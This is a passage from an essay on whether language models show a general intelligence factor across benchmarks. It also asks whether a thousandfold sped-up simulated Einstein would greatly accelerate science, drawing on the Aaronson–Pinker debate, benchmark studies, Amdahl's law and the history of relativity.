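He also pointed out that by the 1970s a few lines of code could remember strings of digits far better than any person. People with a good memory for digits tend to have other strong abilities too, but those programs had none, so one can't assume that the positive manifold found in people also holds for machines. He asked, "What is the IQ of GPT-3, or DALL-E, or AlphaGo?" and said the question made no sense.

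Aaronson wasn't so sure. He guessed that dolphins would score higher than cows on any reasonable extension of IQ tests to animals. He also noticed that language models were progressing in mathematics in the same order as people. They had learned arithmetic first, then word problems with several steps, and were still failing at elite competitions. He thought this would be a bizarre coincidence unless mathematical ability existed and the models, having started with little of it, were gaining more.

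A more mundane explanation is that word problems contain arithmetic and competition problems contain long chains of simpler steps, so almost any learner would master arithmetic first and competition problems last. When tasks aren't nested like this, the one that is harder for people can be easier for models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the solver completes a grid of patterns. People get about 81 per cent right when the patterns are pictures, but nine volunteers got only 43 to 44 per cent right on a version made of letters and symbols. The AI models generally did better with the symbols than with the pictures.

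### Language models as test-takers

One can calculate a *g* for AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks (standard sets of questions) as the tests. Krakauer collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Companies don't run every model on every benchmark, so 58 per cent of the possible scores are missing. Eight benchmarks had enough models in common to compare, and all 28 correlations between pairs of them were positive, with an average of 0.82.

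Nineteen models had scores on all of five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component held 90 per cent of the variance, far more than in people. Krakauer then dropped the science test and split the models by release date:

| Released | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
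| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He thinks the fall from 92 to 64 per cent marks the end of a period when every company took the same approach of training bigger models on more text. Some companies then trained models to reason at length before answering, and others specialised in code.

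The last row is weak evidence because it covers only four models. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models on four tests so that the tests were unrelated, chance alone gave a first component of 64 per cent or more about one time in twenty. With four models, this would happen more often. He says the figure is only descriptive. The fall on all five tests, from 92 to 77 per cent between the two middle periods, is better evidence, though it compares two different sets of seven models.

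### Release dates, training data and size

Among children aged 2 to 12, height correlates strongly with vocabulary because older children are taller and know more words. Release date confounds correlations between language models' test scores in the same way, because a model from 2025 beats one from 2020 at practically everything.

To correct for this, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each model scored above or below it. Release date explained 47 to 72 per cent of the variance in scores. With the trend removed, the average correlation between the five tests was still 0.71, and the first component still explained 77 per cent of the variance. So the improvement in newer models explains part of the pattern but leaves much of it unexplained.

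Removing the trend still leaves other things that models have in common. Companies train them on overlapping collections of text from the internet, so a model that has learned more from that text will do better on questions about both law and history. Companies also know which benchmarks people will use to judge their models, and try to raise their scores on all of them. Neither of these has a close equivalent in ordinary testing of people.

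Model size is another candidate. In the Oxford thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the dominant factor in benchmark scores is largely a stand-in for size. Kearns builds size into the statistical model before looking for abilities. This statistical model fits the data better than ordinary factor analysis and predicts scores on unseen benchmarks better than a rival method based on scaling.

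Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample than Krakauer, with 591 models left after they discarded near-copies, and used 12 tests. The average correlation was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance. That figure isn't directly comparable with Krakauer's 90 per cent, because Ilić and Gignac gave the knowledge and reading tests an extra factor of their own, which accounted for some of the variance. With an average correlation of 0.73 across 12 tests, a first principal component would have accounted for at least 75 per cent.

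They also found that a model's number of parameters correlated with its general score at 0.54. Parameter count therefore explains only about 29 per cent of the variance in general scores, which makes it a poor measure of general ability on its own. That doesn't refute Kearns, because the amount of training text also matters, and a small model trained on more text can outperform a larger one trained on less.

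Ilić and Gignac cautiously called their result "artificial general ability" and left open whether the models had intelligence or only achievement, like a student who had crammed for every exam. None of the 12 tests was spatial, and tests that resemble one another correlate more strongly. But verbal tests in people correlate with one another at only 0.55 to 0.60, so the similarity of the tests probably doesn't fully explain their result.

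The number of factors also depends on the test-takers and the tests. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, while Haznitrama and colleagues analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found one factor.

Subtracting the general component from test scores produces negative correlations by itself. If you rewrite a student's five marks as distances from her own average, they must add up to zero, so a high mark in one subject forces the rest down. For five tests with equal weights and equal leftover variance, the average correlation must be −1/4. Krakauer subtracted the general component to look for specialised abilities in what remained. He found that 7 of the 10 correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and concluded that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But that average is almost exactly what subtraction alone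 would produce under those conditions. The positive pairs, such as competition mathematics with graduate science, are more interesting, but his own checks didn't confirm a second component.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, publishes a single score for each model called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI builds it from 41 benchmarks. Few models have taken all of them, so the method relies on overlaps. If one model has taken tests 1 and 2 and another has taken tests 2 and 3, their results on test 2 connect the other two. Each benchmark then gets an S-shaped curve:

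expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>).

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model with *C* equal to *D* should score 50%. Epoch AI uses such curves to turn an index value back into expected scores on particular benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single number per model predicts the models' benchmark scores very well. That accuracy is better evidence of a general ability than the index itself, since any index with one number per model makes models look as if they differ in only one way. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 within a category such as mathematics or coding, and only a little lower, 0.68, between categories. Epoch warns that release dates can raise these correlations, since models released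 years apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

Like *g*, the index lacks a scale with meaningful units. Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, gives that model 167 and GPT-5 150, but the 17-point gap isn't an amount of capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that modelling assumptions fix the intervals between scores, as they do for IQ. We can use the scores to predict that Astra should do better than GPT-5 on a given benchmark, and roughly by how much, but not to conclude that it is 11 per cent more capable.

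Epoch AI also calculated principal components from its wider collection of benchmarks, estimating missing scores from those of similar models. The first component explained about half the variance, close to the human figure and well below Krakauer's. The second was borderline distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks, but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all made by Anthropic, and the five lowest were all made by OpenAI.

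The post offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers can only improve performance on all of them together. In a "contingent" world, every skill takes separate work, but companies pay for all of it because customers want every skill. The contingent world matches Pinker's car market, so his comparison may suit language models better than people, whose parents don't choose how good they will be at arithmetic or vocabulary.

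Benchmark scores would look much the same whether they reflected one general ability or developers' choices about what to train. Epoch counts "Claudiness" as slight evidence for the second explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models turned out to be unexceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training material for particular industries, which would be odd if one general ability were enough for all of them.

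### A shared design

There is a good reason to expect people's scores on different tests to correlate positively (the positive manifold), and it doesn't apply to machines in general. Nearly everyone has eyes, language, a long-term memory and a body to control. Tests therefore compare people who share one basic design and differ in how well it works. Anything that affects the whole brain, such as an illness or the quality of its neurons, will raise or lower many scores together.

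AI systems need not have any components in common. Suppose we added a chess engine and self-driving software to Krakauer's table, with new columns for chess and driving. Each would score highest in its own column and zero in history and law. The new columns would correlate weakly, or even negatively, with the old ones. The *g* of language models therefore depends on the table including only language models.

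Language models do share a design, however. Nearly all of them are transformers, a type of neural network, and companies have improved them largely by adding data and computing power, which raise many scores at once. Computing power might then improve many abilities together in models, as good neurons do in brains. This is plausible and fits what Kearns found about size, but Constantin needed *g* to be a feature of intelligence, and this explanation makes it a feature of one family of machines.

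### Gadgets

In Aaronson's June post, Pinker expected separate gadgets, each built for its own job. For work done in text, however, Epoch AI describes models that "at least try to 'do it all'" as dominant, although some prominent specialised ones remain, such as a tool that completes lines of code. Someone can now ask the same model to translate a letter, summarise a contract and debug a program.

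This counts against Pinker's forecast about products, but not so clearly against his view of intelligence. If the world is contingent in Epoch's sense, a language model is more like a collection of abilities, each with its own source, than a wonder stuff.

### Email, briefs, driving and proofs

Pinker wrote in June 2022 that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show how well it could fake one. He thought this was because the program had no way of representing what anybody intended. He was describing the present, but his explanation implied that larger text predictors would have the same trouble. Google and Microsoft now offer AI-written drafts in their email programs. Lawyers were quick to try AI too, and in 2023 a judge in New York fined two of them over a brief in which ChatGPT had invented the precedents. Pinker was wrong about how people would use these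 systems, though the invented cases are the kind of error he had in mind.

On driving, Pinker said in July that AI seemed "years if not decades away" from surpassing people. Aaronson replied that the best prototypes, such as Waymo's, already seemed very close to human drivers in safety, at least as taxis in a city they had detailed maps of. Waymo has since carried paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, and its own published comparisons show that its cars cause fewer injuries per mile than human drivers do. Aaronson was closer to right, including about the conditions. But Pinker had added that progress in driving came from engineering "specifically directed at the problem", and Waymo's cars support that claim.

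Aaronson said that by the end of the decade people would know whether language models could produce original mathematical proofs and scientific hypotheses, but he made no firm prediction about proofs. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it hasn't released. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so outsiders can verify the logic themselves. They still have to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript and that the result is new. The results without Lean proofs are so far unverified claims by the company. OpenAI says they could contain errors, and mathematicians have had no time to go through them.

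The claim that AI can solve very hard problems with known answers is easier to check. The Chinese outlet QbitAI, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of research-level problems. When that level launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent, on an earlier version of the set.

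The evidence on whether AI systems can form hypotheses is less clear. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Anthropic said Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. But *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* in The New York Times reports that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

### Uneven results

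If one ability lay behind all these successes, a model that does research-level mathematics should have little trouble using a list of its own moves in a simple game. Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models on a game in which the player searches boxes for hidden tokens without looking in the same place twice. The models could consult a record of every earlier move. Eleven people, without any record, scored 0.88 out of 1 on the harder picture version, while several models dropped almost to zero. GPT-5's score on pictures rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easier picture version, and its scores varied widely across three identical runs.

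These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The result still shows how little a general score can predict about performance on a particular task. In Krakauer's table, scores on a programming test and a hard test of general knowledge correlated at only 0.04. Dhar and colleagues found that models that did well on the ARC puzzles didn't reliably do well at everyday jobs such as picking out names from a text.

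Epoch AI suggested testing for a deep general ability with a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no model has trained on. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions, comes fairly close. When it appeared in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5 per cent, though such models already did extremely well on many other tests. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent. The first result fits the contingent world. The second could mean that general ability had grown quickly or that developers had worked on this kind of puzzle, and we can't tell which from the scores.

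Scores also depend on the harness, the software that passes the puzzle to the model and manages what it remembers. The 62.7 per cent comes from the standard harness of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own memory-management features. OpenAI says that Astra has saturated the test, while the foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison with other models. The 37-point gap makes it hard to say how much of the ability is in the model rather than the harness.

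Research is a better test of breadth than any puzzle, because it requires both judgement about what is worth doing and the skill to do it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which by the company's own measurements can do a few days' worth of well-defined research under human direction. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) independently tested somewhat older models in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and the authors may have been harsh on rival answers to their own questions. Still, the agents failed at the part of the work that nobody had specified for them,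 where a general ability should have helped most.

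## What a thousandfold speed-up would buy

The AI agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested worked fast and competently, and the original authors still rejected the agents' research. Aaronson's simulated Einstein might avoid this problem, because he would have Einstein's judgement and run a thousand times faster. But several readers of the 2022 debate doubted that the extra speed would take him much further than the real Einstein got, though some of their reasons are much better than others.

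### A mediocre physicist and a fast dog

In a comment to Aaronson, Ernest Davis imagined a "stick-in-the-mud" scientist of 1910 who, like quite a few people at the time, rejected special relativity, atoms, the kinetic theory of heat and Darwinian evolution. Davis expected that running this man a thousand times faster would produce thousands of mediocre papers and no great breakthroughs. Yet the man might have done as well as Einstein or Planck on something like an IQ test. Davis concluded that speed has little to do with genius, and that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about a fast Einstein either.

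The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had made a similar point in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He asked whether a dog's mind would ever reach a human insight if it ran fast enough to live through a thousand years. Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, observes in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and that dogs are likewise more intelligent than worms, even if we can't pinpoint why.

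The dog can't write anything down or read what another dog wrote, so very little would accumulate over its thousand years. A commenter called lewikee offered a more favorable example, a ten-year-old at a school desk who never gets bored and never stops learning. She might not prove the Riemann hypothesis, but she would certainly do better work than an identical child who wanted to go out and play. Davis's physicist is somewhere between the two, because he can read and learn but has already read the evidence for atoms and rejected it.

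Another commenter, Douglas Knight, asked why we shouldn't just say that Planck was worth 1,000 ordinary physicists. (He said that the physicist Lev Landau had put it at 10,000.) But if 1,000 ordinary physicists could replace Planck, the mediocre man running a thousand times faster would be as good as Planck, which Davis finds unbelievable. Someone who assumes there are no atoms could write a thousand papers without explaining them.

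Speed can improve quality, though. A weak chess player who has a thousand times as long for each move will blunder less, and to his opponent he will seem a better player. Hutter notes that many AI programs also give better answers the longer they run, but that in complicated learning problems they tend to level off short of the best possible answer. Someone who has mastered a simple game such as noughts and crosses already plays it perfectly, so more speed can't improve their play.

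So Davis's example shows that speed can't replace judgement, but not that speed is worthless to somebody who has judgement. He allowed that a fast Einstein might have found relativity almost as quickly as Aaronson said, but questioned how much more would have followed.

### The view from inside and outside

Davis's second complaint was that if you filmed all of human history and played the film a thousand times faster, everything would happen a thousand times as fast, and he asked, "So what?"

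Hutter had worked through this case ten years earlier. He imagines a society of simulated people in a simulated world. If their computer speeds up minds and surroundings equally, the inhabitants can't tell. To them, lectures last as long as before and dinner takes as long to cook. They could notice the change only by looking out at the real world, where everyone would seem "slower (but not dumber)".

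The speed-up matters a great deal to people outside the simulation. They could record the simulated society and watch it in slow motion, but at a thousandfold speed-up, a one-year recording would take them a thousand years to watch. Hutter expects that if the computers kept getting faster, outsiders would eventually be able to measure only crude statistics. A society that compressed its information as far as possible would even look like random noise to them. They couldn't tell whether the people inside had become more intelligent. Davis's film therefore leaves out what Aaronson cares about, that most of us would still be living at the old speed.

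Aaronson's Einstein is a fast mind dealing with slow physicists and slow laboratories, a case Hutter considers separately from that of a sped-up world. Such a mind can think longer about each observation, which should improve its decisions, but it gets fewer observations for every hour it experiences. Hutter suspects there is a limit to what anyone can do with a fixed amount of information, though he admits this is much less clear than the limit on how much information a mind can take in.

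Hutter also considers spending the extra computing power on more people instead of faster ones. No individual would become more intelligent, but a larger society could invent more each year. Whether the society as a whole would become more intelligent is uncertain. An ant colony seems cleverer than an ant, but Hutter sees no clear sign that decisions improve as more people take part.

### Einstein's later decades

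In *Einstein-Years*, a post on his blog 4 gravitons, the theoretical physicist Matthew von Hippel looked to Einstein's life for evidence of what Einstein would do with more time. Nobody can observe a thousand Einstein-years, he wrote, but we have the 76 that Einstein lived. In 1905, Einstein published five papers that transformed physics. He then developed general relativity, and later explored that theory and challenged quantum mechanics. After that, he spent decades looking for a unified theory of physics and, as far as von Hippel knows, made no useful progress.

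Einstein's decline came later than this might suggest. In 1935, at 56, he published with Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen an argument about quantum mechanics that physicists still discuss. But he worked on his unified theory until he died, and it failed.

Aaronson had specified a thousand years "in peak mental condition", but von Hippel doesn't think Einstein's trouble was his age. He doubts that older physicists think much less well than younger ones, unless they have dementia. In von Hippel's view, Einstein had the right background, temperament and interests for one set of problems. Each success then shaped what interested him next, until his interests led him to a theory that was never going to work. Von Hippel suspects that any genius given a thousand years would stop making progress in the same way.

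Douglas Hofstadter, one of the six people in the original emails, had made a similar point about composers in *Metamagical Themas*, in a passage that a commenter quoted to Aaronson. Hofstadter says that even Mozart had a "cognitive style", a rut he couldn't leave, and that nobody should blame him for not anticipating Chopin. On this view, if Mozart had composed for another thousand years, he would have written an enormous amount of music in the same style.

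In comments he collected on his blog, New Savanna, the literary scholar William Benzon compares ideas to diamonds, most of which come from a rock called kimberlite. Suppose a robot finds diamonds a thousand times faster than a human miner and costs a hundred times as much per hour. In kimberlite, each diamond costs a tenth of what it did. In the middle of Vermont, where there are no diamonds, the robot's speed doesn't help. Benzon suspects that Einstein spent about ten years in kimberlite and the rest of his life in Vermont, and that a faster Einstein would have searched the same barren ground more thoroughly.

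He adds that luck matters, because two equally good prospectors may start 100 miles and 3,000 miles from the nearest deposit. This part of the comparison supports Aaronson. At 20 miles a day the journeys take 5 days and 150 days, but at a thousand times that pace they take about 7 minutes and 3.6 hours. Speed therefore makes a bad starting point much less important, but only if the prospector is willing to leave Vermont, and von Hippel worries that Einstein wouldn't have been willing.

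Aaronson accepted that Einstein at his peak, given a thousand years and all of modern knowledge, might have found little more than he did and written a thousand times as many tracts on world government. But he thought this a "radical, non-obvious position", not a reasonable default. The modern knowledge matters, because Einstein's failure to unify physics partly reflects how much was still unknown when he died in 1955, before anybody had proposed quarks. A simulation that had read the later literature might choose a different problem or the same one, and we can't tell which from Einstein's one life.

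### A population of scientists

Von Hippel doesn't think any of this defeats Aaronson's argument. Einstein working alone for a century would not have produced the Standard Model, the modern theory of particles, which took many physicists a century. But if the computer simulates a whole population of scientists, with new geniuses growing up as the years go by, then "the argument works again". This would take more computing power, but the argument requires only that it be possible. At a thousand times normal speed, such a community would do a century's thinking in about five weeks.

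Science needs newcomers. Planck wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth wins less by persuading its opponents than because they die and a new generation grows up used to it. Aaronson saw it as an advantage that software never gets old, but a community of a thousand immortal professors might be quite a bad one. A commenter called Disco Magog asked him whether there was any one physicist, living or dead, whose copies he would want to replace the entire profession. Aaronson replied that nobody would have to choose one, since an AI could simulate many people in conversation.

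This answers the objection about depletion better than any argument about Einstein alone could, but it doesn't fully settle the matter. The physicists who built the Standard Model also had particle accelerators. Von Hippel's confidence rests on the idea that technology is good at brute force and that "brute force eventually triumphs", but Pinker's next objection is about problems that brute force doesn't solve.

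### Searching through theories

Pinker argued that a constant speed-up is of little use on an exponential problem. The number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching a thousand times faster would save only "a rounding error". He is right, but so is John Lawrence Aspden, another commenter, who replied that it would not be a rounding error because the search would run a thousand times faster.

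Suppose we write each theory as a string of *n* binary digits, or bits. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> strings of that length. Someone who tries *N* strings blindly can cover every string up to a length of roughly log<sub>2</sub> *N*. Trying 1,000 times as many in the same period raises the limit by

log<sub>2</sub> 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits.

So the fast searcher can reach theories about ten bits (enough to specify two letters of the alphabet) longer than the slow one can.

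The effect on the time is easier to see with an imaginary physicist who tests one idea a minute, day and night:

| Bits left to guess | Time at normal speed | Time at 1,000 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 year | 9 hours |
| 29 | 1,000 years | 1 year |
| 39 | 1 million years | 1,000 years |
| 49 | 1 billion years | 1 million years |

The speed-up always moves a problem up one row. This turns a hopeless project in the second row into a year's work, but makes no practical difference to a problem in the fourth.

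Aaronson's reply, that the simulated Einstein would already have Einstein's shortcuts, concerns the table's first column, because a physicist with good instincts has fewer bits to guess. If a theory takes 1,000 bits to write down and his instincts settle 980 of them, he has to guess only the other 20. That would take the physicist in the table about two years and his fast copy less than a day.

Still, the shortcuts that worked for one theory may not work for the next. The journalist Ian Leslie describes great scientists' convictions as search heuristics that lead them to look in places the data alone would not suggest. Kepler's Neoplatonism led him to put the Sun at the centre, and Faraday's Christianity led him to expect that apparently separate forces were one. Einstein's conviction that the universe is a unified whole may have helped him find relativity, but it presumably also kept him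 working on his unified theory for decades.

A problem with a large space of possibilities isn't always as hard as it looks. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) gives the example of 3-SAT, a logical puzzle for which computer scientists expect no method that is fast in every case. Engineers still solve instances of it every day when they design circuits, because these instances tend to be easier than the worst ones. A better method can also save more time than a faster machine. The fast Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, cut the work for *N* data points from about *N*<sup>2</sup> steps to about *N* log *N*. For a million points, that is roughly 50,000 times fewer steps.

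Pinker's calculation therefore still sets a limit. A thousandfold speed-up adds about ten bits of guessing for anyone, including Einstein, so a theory 30 bits beyond his reach would remain beyond his fast copy's. But "rounding error" describes the gain for blind search, which no physicist does. Aaronson's argument still holds for everything Einstein could have found in a thousand years but didn't live to find, though nobody knows how much that is. Each discovery might also shorten the search for the next, as special relativity did for general relativity.

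### Thinking and waiting

Pinker's last objection is that accelerators, space probes and clinical trials produce data "at a rate set by the world", so speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science by as much.

A short formula shows how much it would speed up science. Let *f* be the share of a project's time that people spend thinking, and 1 − *f* the share they spend waiting for the world. If thinking becomes 1,000 times faster and waiting doesn't change, a project that took 1 unit of time now takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/1,000, so the overall gain is

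1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/1,000).

| Share of time spent thinking (*f*) | Gain at 1,000 times the speed | Gain at infinite speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 1,000 |

Suppose a project takes nine years of thought and one year of measurement. Speeding up the thought a thousandfold cuts it to a little over three days, but the project still takes just over a year. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 to explain why adding processors to a computer helps less than one might hope. Sandberg cites it to make the same point.

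So Pinker is right unless *f* is 1. But a tenfold gain would bring a century of science in a decade, and it would be odd to dismiss that. A fast scientist also wouldn't have to keep the old balance between thinking and experiment. With a thousand hours to plan each hour of laboratory time, he could drop the experiments that don't matter and design the others to answer several questions at once.

A commenter called Fred suggested that AIs could test their theories in virtual worlds instead. This works when we already know the rules. A simulated wind tunnel can test a new wing because we have good equations for air, but a simulated particle accelerator will never reveal a particle that nobody has put into the simulation.

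The size of the equipment matters too. Sandberg describes how sluggish the world is for a fast controller, since large machines take longer to respond than small ones. An experiment by physicists at Yale involves little waiting, because it studies a rubidium atom that responds almost instantly and machines control everything. According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, Anthropic's Claude fires laser pulses of different shapes at the atom, collects the data and does a week's worth of human work in one night. That is still far less than a thousandfold speed-up.

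Human checking may slow research more than the apparatus does. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* describes a researcher who asked ChatGPT and Claude to choose a topic in high-energy physics and write a paper together. The models finished a draft in hours, but people needed weeks to check it.

Software offers a larger test, because programmers don't have to wait for experiments on particles or patients. In September 2026, MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reported a study in which the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. By the formula, making coding 2.8 times faster and changing nothing else would raise releases by 30 per cent if coding were about 36 per cent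 of the work. This estimate is rough, because 180 per cent is the top of the range and more activity isn't the same as faster work. But even in software, much of the work evidently lies outside the part that AI has sped up most.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, accepted the general point in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed thinking about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much more intelligence helps when other things are in short supply. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He listed what might limit intelligence, including slow experiments, missing data and human institutions, but still predicted that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

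That is a tenfold gain, which minds a thousand times faster would produce only if thinking took up about 90 per cent of the time. That share sounds far too high for a field that waits for cells to grow and trials to finish. Amodei's forecast therefore makes sense only if intelligence also shortens the waiting. He argues that it will, because he expects very capable AI to invent better ways of measuring and to work around the other obstacles over time. His company sells AI, so he has an interest in the optimistic answer, but the mechanism is reasonable. The formula's weakest assumption is that *f* is fixed.

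### Relativity in 1862

Mateus Araújo, replying to Pinker, argued that thought was the bottleneck in Aaronson's example. Special relativity needed only Newtonian mechanics and classical electromagnetism, which he said physicists had by 1862, so a superintelligence could have found it 43 years early. General relativity also needed the geometry of curved spaces, but mathematicians developed that without experiments, so a superintelligence could have found it 53 years early.

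The date is slightly wrong. James Clerk Maxwell identified light as an electromagnetic wave in 1862, but he published his full set of field equations in 1865. Many physicists preferred rival theories until Heinrich Hertz produced electromagnetic waves in the late 1880s. A fast Einstein in 1865 would have had to rely on Maxwell's theory without that evidence.

Otherwise the history mostly supports Araújo. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley ran the experiment that is often said to have led to relativity. They tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light, and found no sign of that motion. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that many physicists kept the ether anyway. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects shrink as they move through it, by just enough to hide the effect. Einstein offered his alternative 18 years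 after the experiment, so a lack of data wasn't what delayed him.

Einstein may not have needed the experiment. He told the physicist Robert Shankland that two older observations had influenced him most. One was the slight shift in the apparent positions of stars as the Earth moves, which astronomers had known about since the 1720s. The other was Hippolyte Fizeau's 1851 measurement of the speed of light in moving water.

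General relativity is similar. The main anomaly it explained was in Mercury's orbit, which drifts by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. Urbain Le Verrier reported a discrepancy in 1859 and attributed it to an unseen planet. The mathematics was less ready than Araújo implies, because Bernhard Riemann's lecture on curved spaces was not published until 1868. The tools Einstein used came later, though a fast mathematician could have supplied them.

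Scientists must test theories as well as find them. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) distinguishes explaining a known result, such as Mercury's orbit, from predicting a new one. General relativity predicted that starlight passing the Sun would bend by twice the Newtonian amount, and astronomers confirmed this at the eclipse of May 1919, three and a half years after Einstein finished the theory. To a copy of Einstein thinking a thousand times faster, that wait would have felt like 3,500 years. James Cross asked Aaronson how such an AI would know it had discovered something. Aaronson answered "How did Einstein know?" and quoted Einstein's joke that if the eclipse had contradicted the theory, he would have felt sorry for the dear Lord, because the theory was correct. Einstein was right about general relativity, but his unified theory, which also appealed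 to him for decades, failed.

Relativity is also close to the best case for progress by thought alone. In 1862 nobody had heard of radioactivity or the electron, so even a very fast theorist had little reason to imagine an atomic nucleus. In quantum gravity, the attempt to combine general relativity with quantum theory, physicists have several candidate theories and no experiment to choose between them. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran proposed another in November 2026, in an 83-page preprint written with extensive help from GPT-6 Astra. One physicist pointed to problems that the AI had introduced, and another critic called the preprint a publicity stunt. Even if the paper is correct, it adds another candidate to a field that lacks the data to choose between them.

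### Models trained on old text

Demis Hassabis has proposed an experiment that could test Araújo's claim. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes his "Einstein Test", in which a model learns only what people knew in 1911 and then has to derive something like general relativity. This is easier than it sounds, because by 1911 Einstein had published special relativity, the principle that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and a first calculation of how gravity bends light. Aaronson's simulation starts in 1904, before he had published any of this.

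Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Hassabis's own company, doubts that language models could pass. In *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), he uses general relativity as a case study and argues that such models lack a way to invent new explanations when data is scarce. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, he grants that a language model can pick the most likely of several known explanations, as a docter does with symptoms, and could probably derive general relativity if somebody gave it Einstein's assumptions. But he thinks it can't come up with those assumptions itself. If he is right, running today's models faster would be more like speeding up Davis's physicist than speeding up Einstein.

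Researchers have begun to build models for this kind of test, but we have learned little from them so far. The largest, talkie, learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) published before 1931. Simon Willison notes on his blog that its makers want to know whether such models can come up with inventions that date from after their cutoff. But The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that information about Roosevelt's presidency and the Second World War got into the training text, because old books get new prefaces and library catalogues give wrong dates.

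A smaller model, GPT-1900, learned from 22 billion tokens written before 1900. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that it scored 23.9 per cent on a set of hard school science questions, most with four possible answers. That is about what it would get by guessing, though some of the questions assume knowledge of later science. Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version that its developer trained further on puzzles such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. This version scored 0.58 on the project's own physics test, but it didn't discover the physics independently, because the developer supplied the experimental results and rewarded it for reasoning about them.

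Monitor.hr's *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina*, a Croatian news summary, reports that a project called Machina Mirabilis tried and failed to get relativity and quantum physics out of an AI limited to early twentieth-century knowledge. If the model resembled GPT-1900, which can't answer school science questions, its failure is unsurprising and is no evidence of what a simulation of Einstein would do.

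Using a modern model instead creates a different problem. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, a paper from October 2026, tested a model with 20 billion parameters on pairs of rival explanations. The model had to choose the one that reinterpreted the evidence in the way that science later accepted. Three pairs came from history and two were invented. The model chose correctly in 87 per cent of trials when it saw the real names, but renaming every quantity reduced its accuracy to 48 per cent, or chance. Even then, it was right every time on relativity, because it could recognise the expression (1 − *v*<sup>2</sup>)<sup>−1/2</sup> whatever the letters were called.

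Einstein's theory may be too famous to use. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose that a committee of experts choose a historical breakthrough the AI has never seen, and give the AI a curated collection of everything known up to that point and nothing later. They admit that preparing the collection would be difficult. It would also have to be large enough to train a capable model, and the earlier the breakthrough, the less text there is.

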